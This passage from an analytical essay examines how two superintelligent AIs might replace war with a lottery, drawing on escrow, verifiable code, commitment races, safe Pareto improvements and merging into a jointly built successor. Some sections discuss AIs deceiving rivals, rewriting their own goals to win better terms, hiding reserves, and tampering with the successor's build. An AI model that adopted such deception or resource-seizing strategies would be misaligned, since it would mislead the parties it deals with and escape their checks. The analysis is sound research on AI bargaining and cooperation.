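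A factory or a star is different, because a contract can record that B now owns A's factories while A's machines still occupy them. The contract also needs a sensor or witness to report whether A has handed them over, and A could interfere with that report. Sun and colleagues make the general point that a commitment can be perfectly credible and still fail because the information fed into it is false.

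Code can only partly enforce the transfer of resources that respond only to digital commands. If a factory starts only when it receives a certain key, a contract that gives the key to B temporarily stops A from using the factory. A could replace the lock, and would have good reason to, since it has physical possession and nothing else. Digital control is therefore most useful for assets that are hard to rebuild, such as advanced chips with the lock inside the circuit, and least useful for land and raw materials.

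The ledger can be a weak point. Sun and colleagues describe operators who see other users' transactions before recording them and insert their own ahead of them for profit. An operator working for A could hold back B's message until it missed a deadline. Many existing systems rely on detecting and penalising cheats because a full cryptographic guarantee costs more. Sun and colleagues think this approach is inadequate when a rare act of cheating can be enormously profitable, and they mention losses of $20 million from mismatches between what cheats stood to gain and what they risked.

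### Language models that read each other's programs

Researchers have recently let language models play games with visible programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) began by testing whether models could read strategic code. The models were given 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time. It still got 84 percent when every name in the code was replaced with meaningless characters, so it was not just relying on helpful labels.

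That is impressive for a model released in early 2025, but the programs were small, and the models did worse on programs that made random choices. B would need a much more reliable answer about a much larger program that might be designed to mislead it.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other over ten rounds and could rewrite them between rounds. The researchers told some players simply to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive players tried to exploit others most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not score much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite earlier work in which agents trained by trial and error failed to settle into cooperation even though their policies were visible.

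The players in this experiment saw the program their opponent had used in the previous round, but not the one it was about to use. B is in a similar position, because it can read A's current code but A might change it later. Repetition limited the damage, since a player who fell for a trick could write a defence for the next round, but the loser of a single draw for everything would not expect another round.

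Later work covers single games and formal agreements. *CoopEval* (2026) puts six language models into four social dilemmas, each played once, and compares four types of mechanism for sustaining cooperation, including a mediator. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) has models negotiate their own contracts, some in ordinary language and some in executable code. Such experiments can show whether models would choose good terms, but they are less informative about enforcement, because a model in a game cannot use force to overturn the result.

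### When both sides lock in demands

The same tools that make a promise believable also make a threat believable. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done. Each locks in its demand during the delay, and then they discover that no division can satisfy both.

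A and B could make the same mistake over the odds of their draw. Suppose each can either wait or lock in the earlier demand for at least a 60 percent chance of winning. If only one locks in, the other accepts a 40 percent chance, since that is still better than war.

| | B waits | B locks in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.50 to each | 0.40 to A, 0.60 to B |
| **A locks in 60%** | 0.60 to A, 0.40 to B | 0.32 to each |

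A does better by locking in its demand if it thinks B is less than about 56 percent likely to do the same. If each side locks in with that probability, they go to war 31 percent of the time, and the contest is worth 0.44 to each instead of 0.5. A could promise to drop its demand if B had locked in an incompatible one. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that B could exploit this exception by making a high demand, so A might prefer a demand with no exceptions.

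The organisation's research agenda concentrates on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. One type is a renegotiation program. It leaves an agent's demand unchanged, but if the demands clash and the other side has a similar program, it proposes a less destructive outcome. The agents adopt that outcome if their programs' proposals match. In the agenda's example, one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, while the other demands 80 percent and threatens to set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, both AIs keep their demands, but a clash leads to a struggle for control without the device.

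A and B could use a lottery as their less destructive outcome. They would keep their incompatible demands, and when those clashed they would hold a draw that gave each the same chance of winning as the war would. Another type of improvement, a surrogate goal, deals with blackmail. An agent builds a successor that dislikes some otherwise harmless event slightly more than real damage, in the hope that a blackmailer will threaten that event instead. This might help a winner whose defeated rival threatened to destroy the stake.

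A safety net can also encourage bigger demands. The agenda cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, agents will choose an arrangement that leaves none of them worse off than if it had conceded completely. For A and B, that means at least 0.40 each after a clash. If each still locked in 56 percent of the time, this would raise the value of the contest from 0.44 to 0.47. But if each got exactly 0.40 after a clash, locking in would never do worse than waiting and would sometimes do better. Both would then always lock in and get 0.40, less than the 0.44 they had without the safety net.

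A fair draw after every clash would give them 0.5 even if both always locked in. But each side would still be left with a reckless demand if the other turned out to have no renegotiation program. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to join the arrangement only if doing so does not lead the other side to demand more. It has two candidate tests for this and has not settled which is needed. One requires A to make the same demand it would have made if B had stayed out. The other requires A to make the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that B would stay out.

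The sides could also disagree about the safety net. If A proposed a draw with 55 percent odds in its favour and B proposed an even one, they would be bargaining again. The 2024 result offers a way around this, but it assumes that each program can verify what the other would have done in circumstances that never arose, which is especially difficult with neural networks. The organisation also worries that early AI systems will make crude commitments that rule out better arrangements later, and reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material.

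Even if renegotiation brings A and B to a draw, they still need a way to enforce its result.

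## Merging into a joint successor

The loser of a draw fights because it still exists, wants the resources and has some means of taking them. A more drastic proposal than escrow or verified code is to remove the loser. A and B build a third AI together, give it everything they own and shut down. This joint successor then runs the draw and carries out the result.

### Trading or merging

Dai suggested merging in the same 2008 message in which he asked who could act as a third party for the last two powers. He compared AIs to two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each keeps secrets from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds another, which is making sure that the merged firm's managers keep serving its owners.

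Two AIs could create a third that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. They would have to check only once, while building it, that it would pursue the agreed goal. If merging is this easy, Dai thought, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

The proposal relies on a new AI being easier to check than an old one, and ordinary software shows why it might be. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions that are much harder to follow. As *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explains, someone who receives a compiled program has no guarantee that it came from the source code its supplier shows, and seldom knows exactly which compiler produced it. B would be in this position if A handed over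 source code and claimed to be running it. If the two sides together write the successor's source code, choose the compiler and watch the installation, neither has to take the other's word for any step.

### Secure joint construction

People who discussed the idea online credit Tim Freeman with a procedure called secure joint construction. In its basic form, it lets one agent, A, prove to another, B, what it is. A tells B that it runs a certain program. They then build a new machine that runs this program, and each monitors the work. A transfers all its resources to the machine and shuts down. B then knows what controls those resources, whatever A was before.

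A merger uses the same method:

1. A and B bargain over the program that their successor will run.
2. They build the successor at a site that both monitor, and each checks that it runs the agreed program.
3. Each side transfers all its resources to the successor.
4. A and B shut down.

The successor's program can deal with the risk that, in the third step, A transfers everything and B keeps its weapons. If only one of them transfers its resources, the successor acts exactly as that one would have acted. It tosses the coin only if both have transferred everything.

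| | B transfers | B keeps its resources |
|---|---|---|
| **A transfers** | 0.50 to each | 0.32 to each |
| **A keeps its resources** | 0.32 to each | 0.32 to each |

A never does worse by transferring, whatever B does. Honouring a lost draw was a prisoner's dilemma because the loser already knew the result, whereas here both sides act before the draw. The table assumes that a side transfers either everything or nothing, but a side could hide reserves, which is as much of a problem here as it was with escrow. The table also assumes that the successor could fight for A as effectively as A could have, which may not be true halfway through a handover.

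Joint construction also avoids the need for matching code, which limited Tennenholtz's programs. The makers build only one successor, so they don't have to be similar to each other.

A successor could also help when one side has a secret weapon. Suppose B has the hidden weapon from the earlier example, which raises its chance of winning a war to 80 percent. Under the agreed program, the successor could wait until both sides have shut down, inspect everything it has received, work out each side's chance of winning the war, and hold a lottery with those odds. B would get its 80 percent chance, and A would no longer be running when the weapon was revealed.

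Merging suits only agents that do not mind being shut down. An agent that wants paperclips loses nothing by shutting down if its successor makes as many as the agent would have. An agent that wants to rule in person, or to store an enormous number in its own memory, would accept the merger only if it regarded the successor as itself.

### How a successor would weigh two goals

There is a well-known argument for giving the successor a weighted sum of its makers' goals. It comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose that A, B and the successor all meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and agree on the probability of every outcome. Suppose also that whenever A and B are both indifferent between two options, the successor is too. The successor's utility must then be

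*U* = *w*A × *U*A + *w*B × *U*B

plus a constant that makes no difference to its choices. If the successor also sides with either maker whenever the other does not mind, both weights are positive.

We can see why by plotting every option on a graph, with its value to A on one axis and its value to B on the other. Each maker is indifferent between two options at the same point, so the successor must be too, and its utility therefore depends only on the point's position. A fair coin toss between two options lies halfway between them on the graph. The successor is an expected-utility maximizer, so it values the toss at the average of the two options' values. Its utility must therefore change at a constant rate along any straight line, and only a weighted sum of the makers' values (plus a constant) does that.

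Harsanyi wanted a moral conclusion. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit him with the first compelling case for adding up people's welfare, which Mill, Sidgwick and Hare had taken for granted. A and B need not care about morality, and for them the weights would reflect bargaining power.

The options worth bargaining over lie on the Pareto frontier, the edge of the graph where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. If A and B settled for a point inside the edge, they would pass up a deal that was better for at least one of them and no worse for the other.

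With the squared curve, a successor that puts weight *w* on A's goal and gives A a share *x* has a utility of

*w* × *x*² + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *x*)²

The second derivative of this expression is 2 for every *w*, so its graph is U-shaped and highest at one end. Giving everything to A (*x* = 1) is worth *w*, and giving everything to B (*x* = 0) is worth 1 − *w*. The successor therefore gives everything to A if *w* is above 0.5 and everything to B if it is below. If *w* is exactly 0.5, the two extremes tie, and an equal split is worth half as much as either.

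| Utility of share *x* | A's share if *w* = 0.4 | A's share if *w* = 0.5 | A's share if *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* (concave) | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| *x* (linear) | 0 | any share | 100% |
| *x*² (convex) | 0 | 0 or 100% | 100% |

Two agents with the square-root curve can reach any split by adjusting the weights. With A and B, the side with the larger weight gets everything. The other side is certain to get nothing, while a war is worth 0.32 to it, so it refuses to merge.

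The same result appears on a graph of A's utility against B's. If both agents have the square-root curve, the fixed splits form an arc that bulges outwards, and each pair of weights selects one point on it. If both have the squared curve, the arc bends inwards, and the best options are the lotteries on the straight line between "A gets everything" and "B gets everything". Equal weights then make all these lotteries tie, while unequal weights give everything to the agent with the larger weight.

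In a later version of the proposal, the AIs therefore bargain over a probability distribution of weights and then draw the actual weights from it. If A's weight is equally likely to be 1 or 0, the merger is worth 0.5 to each side. For risk-seeking agents, merging is a way of holding the lottery, but they still have to agree on its odds.

### Paperclips and staples

Less than two months after proposing mergers, Dai gave a case in which they fail (*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, 2008). One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or each convert half the universe.

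If the paperclip and staple AIs build a successor that adds up their utilities, it gets 1 for enough paperclips and 1 for enough staples. It will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, however small the difference. If paperclips have a 90 percent chance of success and staples 89 percent, the successor makes only paperclips. A staple AI that knows these figures in advance will not agree to merge. Weighting paperclips at about 0.497 and staples at about 0.503 would make the two goals tie, but any later news about factories or raw materials would break the tie.

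Dai thought each AI should accept only a merger that gave it close to a 50 percent chance of success. A reader asked whether the figure should instead depend on how each AI would do in a war. It should, because 50 percent is right only if the sides are evenly matched and expect a war to do little damage. Whichever figure is used, the successor would have to prefer a gamble between the two goals to certain success at either one. Standard decision theory does not allow this, because the value of a gamble always lies between the values of its outcomes. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational one but agree to merge into an "irrational" one, and that the definition of rationality might need to expand.

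Another reader suggested a simpler solution. Both AIs would first hand over their power, and a coin toss they both trust would then decide which of their utility functions the new AI will maximize. With the figures above, paperclips would have a 45 percent chance of success and staples 44.5 percent. The new AI would be an ordinary expected-utility maximizer with a single goal, and its makers, who wanted the gamble, would have no more decisions to make.

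### Ngo's objections to the coin

Richard Ngo, who raised the worry about reneging, thinks the need for a coin is a sign of a deeper problem. In an essay, he looks for a "scale-free" theory of agency, which would apply equally to parts of a mind, whole minds, companies and countries. He asks what a coalition of expected-utility maximizers would look like, using the example of Alice and Bob, who each have utility linear in cake. A successor that maximizes a weighted average of their utilities either gives all the cake to Alice, gives it all to Bob, or does not care who gets it. If it does not care, the slightest incentive could sway it.

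Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide who gets everything. Ngo expects the loser to renege, and also objects that the pair would no longer be acting as an expected-utility maximizer, because no such agent can prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes.

A critic replied that an agent that values money at its square would stake $1 on a fair coin toss for $2. Ngo answered that this agent would still rather have the $2 than the toss. Both are right, because a risk-seeking agent can prefer a toss to getting the average of its prizes for certain, but never to getting the better prize for certain.

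Another critic argued that two merging AIs would want to reach the Pareto frontier, and that the mergers that reach it are those that produce a maximizer of some weighted sum of their utility functions. If the frontier is curved, the AIs can choose the weights and build the successor directly, but if it is flat, they toss a coin to decide which maximizer to build. The coin toss answers the objection about preferences because no agent has to prefer it to both outcomes. A prefers it to a victory for B, B prefers it to a victory for A, and the successor does not have to prefer it. The critic expected realistic agents to have curved frontiers and so rarely need coins, but agents whose utility is convex in resources would still need them.

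Ngo also pointed out that Harsanyi's theorem allows a weighted average of utilities but does not cover a probability distribution over weighted averages. However, the theorem describes what the successor must prefer once it exists, not how its makers must choose among possible successors. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, even includes the coin in his proof by assuming that a machine can generate a random number before it receives any information and use it to choose one policy permanently. Under this assumption, the policies on the Pareto frontier are the ones that maximize some weighted sum of utilities. The coin toss between A and B is one of these policies, tied with the others at equal weights.

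Critch acknowledges that, because of this tie, the weights identify a flat stretch of the frontier rather than a single point, and some points on it may be worse for one side than having no deal. For A and B, equal weights fit every lottery from 0 to 100 percent, but only those between 32 and 68 percent are better than war for both. The two would therefore have to write the odds into the successor's program. Critch suggests adjusting the players' utilities slightly so that the frontier curves. This might work for risk-neutral agents, whose equal split already lies on the frontier. For A and B, an equal split is worth only 0.25 to each, and it would have to be worth more than 0.5 for the frontier to curve.

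A third critic thought that Alice and Bob could do without a coin. If they are equally powerful, they could build a successor that gives the cake to whoever is easier to satisfy. Suppose it can make 10 percent more cake for one of them, and each is equally likely to be that person. Each then expects 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 of a normal cake, slightly more than the 0.5 expected from a fair toss. Ngo replied that this fails as soon as the bargaining is slightly less than ideal. Each side would have reason to make its own goal look easy to satisfy, and a side that already knew its goal was harder to satisfy would refuse the deal. A coin toss gives up the small gain but is harder to manipulate.

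Ngo objects more broadly that a successor with a fixed goal cannot keep respecting both sides' interests when something happens that neither foresaw. He would rather have coalitions adopt procedures that each member does best by following honestly, such as "I cut, you choose". That procedure would not satisfy A and B. The side that cuts expects the other to take the larger piece, so it cuts the resources in half, and half is worth 0.25 to each side, which is less than war is worth.

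He also mentions Scott Garrabrant, who rejects the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, partly so that agents can commit to values such as fairness. A successor not bound by this axiom could prefer a fair coin toss to a certain victory for either side. But once the coin had landed in A's favour, A's victory would be certain, and the successor would want to toss again. To stop after one toss, it would have to treat the result as fair because of the earlier toss, or stick to its plan as McClennen's resolute chooser does.

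Ngo has since worked on a formal theory of coalitions. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) models each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both what the agent expects and what it favours. An agent benefits from joining a group if the group's distribution scores better by that agent's standards than the agent's own distribution does. Averaging the members' distributions has the same effect as picking a member at random and letting it dictate, which is what the coin does. Lee and colleagues prove that a group formed this way can never benefit one member without harming another. A group that multiplies its members' distributions can benefit everyone, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes.

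The proof compares membership with an agent's own distribution, as if the agent could pursue it unopposed. A cannot do that because B would fight, so the proof does not show that A should reject the coin. The coin is worse for A than an unopposed victory but better than a war.

### When the coin should land

Ngo's objection about reneging depends on when the toss takes place.

| When the coin lands | Who holds the resources | Value to each side before the toss |
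|---|---|---|
| Before A and B build the successor | A and B | 0.32 |
| After they build it, before they transfer anything | A and B | 0.32 |
| After the transfer, while A and B are still running | The successor | 0.50 if the loser has no hidden reserve |
| After A and B have shut down | The successor | 0.50 if no hidden copy survives |

As with escrow, both superintelligences have to hand their resources to the successor before the lottery is drawn. Building the successor in advance makes no difference if the loser still holds its half.

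Once both sides have shut down, they cannot toss a coin by exchanging messages, so the successor has to produce the result. To prevent it from rigging the toss, each side could commit to a secret number before the transfer, as in Blum's method, and then give the number to the successor along with its resources. The successor would combine the two numbers to get the result. If either side withheld its number, the successor would treat that as a failure to transfer.

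The toss should also come before the successor has a goal. A successor that started with equal weights on both goals would have no reason of its own to toss the coin. If it thought A's goal was slightly easier to achieve, it would skip the toss and serve A. A and B could avoid this by having a short, simple program toss the coin and then load the winner's goal. If A wins, the successor will have only A's goal and will not want to reverse the result.

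This design also avoids the risk that an escrow holder will refuse to release the stake, because the successor keeps everything and uses it for the winner's goal.

### When the two sides disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Dai's second example shows how disagreement can prevent a merger. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90 percent sure that it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ. On its own, each would spend the $1 on its guess, because it values the attempt at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 percent chance. It would value an attempt at 1.35, which is less than 2, and leave the safe alone. Both AIs foresee this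 and refuse to merge.

Critch shows that to reach the Pareto frontier, the successor must judge how well an act serves A by A's own beliefs, and how well it serves B by B's, rather than average their beliefs. After each observation, it must also multiply each side's weight by the probability that side had given to the observation, so the side that predicted better gains influence. In the case of the safe, it could try both combinations and give the contents to whichever AI guessed correctly. Each AI would value that plan at 2.7 in advance.

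His own example is a cake that a robot will share between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure the robot's sensors will show a red tint, and Bob is 90 percent sure they will show green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. If the robot starts by weighting their interests equally, a red tint shifts the weights to 90 percent for Alice and 10 percent for Bob, so it gives her the whole cake. A robot with fixed weights does the same thing whatever the colour. It splits the cake if Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, and otherwise gives the whole cake to the person with the greater weight.

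Alice and Bob are risk-averse, since each values the second half of the cake less than the first, but they still prefer to bet because each is confident of winning. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare the effect to a bet about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The birth year matters to nobody until two people bet $100 on it, and then it determines who gets the money.

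Disagreement could therefore replace the coin for A and B. If they find an event that A thinks is 90 percent likely and B thinks is 10 percent likely, they can build a successor that serves A if it happens and B if it does not. Each side values this at 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a fair toss. Even a small disagreement is enough to improve on the toss, since a bet that each side thinks it has a 51 percent chance of winning is worth 0.51 to each. For these agents, a slight shift in the weights away from equality, say from 0.5 to 0.55, gives one side all the resources. The same shift would move only about a tenth of the resources between agents with the square-root curve.

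These gains exist only if A and B still disagree after each has learned what the other believes, as they might if training gave them different initial expectations. If B has seen something that A has not, A should learn from B's confidence instead of betting against it. Critch suggests that a player might give up some control of the machine in exchange for such information. A bet about the world is easier to rig than a coin toss, because one side might secretly bring about the event or already know the answer.

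### Inventing a goal to get a better deal

A merger gives each side a reason to misrepresent what it wants. Ngo imagines an agent that demands more cake because it gets very angry without it. This claim may begin as a lie, but the agent could rewrite itself before the merger so that it really does get angry, and secure joint construction would then confirm the claim. Critch likewise warns that a player may exaggerate how well it would do without a deal, or misreport its beliefs.

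An agent can easily exploit a weighted sum by misreporting its utility. Suppose two agents have the square-root curve and their successor weighs their goals equally. If both are honest, each gets half the resources. If A claims that it needs 60 percent and has no use for less, the successor gives it 60 percent, because that division counts as 1 for A and 0.63 for B, while giving B everything would total only 1. The lie raises A's true utility from 0.71 to 0.77.

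A lottery with fixed odds is more resistant to lying about goals. A's stated goal affects the outcome only if A wins, and the successor then does whatever A asked for, so A does best by telling the truth. This advantage of choosing a single goal by lottery partly answers Ngo's complaint that mergers reward dishonesty.

The sides can still lie about, or change, what odds they would accept. Both prefer a lottery to war if A's chance of winning is between 32 and 68 percent. Suppose they agree to use the midpoint, 50 percent. If A rewrites itself to enjoy fighting, so that war is worth 0.45 to it, the range becomes 45 to 68 percent and the midpoint rises to 56.5. If B does the same, the range shrinks to 45 to 55 percent and the midpoint returns to 50.

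A commenter on Ngo's essay suggested basing the merger on each side's real, original goals, which the other side might reconstruct from records of how developers trained it. The commenter thought a superintelligence could probably guess these goals well, which would make lying less of a problem. Ngo was doubtful, because an agent gets better at deception as its rival gets better at detecting it. Studying how the agent behaved when it was less intelligent would not settle the question either, since a sincere change of values can look much like an improved ability to hide them.

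The commenter replied that AIs might develop ways to reveal their inner workings if the other side did the same. As a precedent, the commenter cited Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy, according to which the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies alone. If a flock of geese set off one country's warning radar, its spies could report that no attack was coming. The spies helped because both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war. But when A and B bargain over odds, one side's gain is the other's loss, so each has more reason to fake what it reveals.

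### Goals that nobody can read

Ngo accepts that joint construction could work for agents whose source code contains an explicit utility function, which the builders can copy into the successor. He thinks the problem remains if A is a neural network whose goals nobody can identify among its weights. Two such agents could still negotiate over a successor that represents a compromise between them, but neither could check that the compromise was faithful.

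Unlike a compromise, a lottery that picks one side outright doesn't require anyone to express the two goals in the same terms or add them together. The builders could put a sealed copy of each network into the successor and have the simple tossing program start the winner's copy and erase the loser's. B would not need to understand A's network, because A would get everything if it won, whatever its goals were. B would only need to know that A's copy could do nothing before the toss. If the container really was sealed, neither side would have to show its rival how it works. This version of merging is nearly the same as escrow, with a simple machine as the holder and a copy of the winner as the recipient.

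It also gives up one advantage of Dai's original proposal, which is that both makers understand the new agent. If A won, any flaws it had would survive in the copy, but they would matter only to A.

Agents that want a compromise, as most risk-averse ones would, need readable goals. A commenter on Ngo's essay argued that if agents with explicit utility functions can merge easily, other agents, including humans, will have an incentive to become such agents so they can join the winning coalition, and may do so before they understand what they want. Ngo saw a historical parallel in dynastic marriages, such as the one that helped unify Spain. Two countries could join because everyone treated the simple interests of their royal families as the interests of the whole population. Ngo was more hopeful than the commenter, partly because the universe is large and few existing agents would want to simplify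 their goals.

### Faults in the successor

Watching the successor being built protects A and B only if they also check the tools used to build it. In 2020, attackers broke into the build server of the software company SolarWinds and added their own code to its updates. The company's source code never changed, so only a forensic inspection of the build machines revealed the tampering, according to *Attestable builds* (2025). By then, many customers in industry and government had received the software. If B supplied the compiler for the successor, A could approve every line of the source code and still get a program that always let B win.

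A and B could each compile the same source code separately with their own tools and compare the results. This would expose a trick by one side but might miss an honest mistake in the source code they both approved. If such a mistake made the successor waste a fifth of the resources or use them for something neither maker wanted, the winner's goal would get 0.8 of the stock, worth 0.64. The merger would then be worth 0.32 to each side before the toss, the same as the war.

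Parties to an ordinary agreement can renegotiate if they notice a mistake, but A and B will have shut down. They could stay running for a while to correct the successor, but they would need some power over it, and the loser of the toss could use that power to overturn the result. It would be safer to finish testing before the toss. A and B could test the tossing program, the transfer of resources and the successor's behaviour with practice goals, but they could not observe how it would behave with a real goal and nobody able to stop it.
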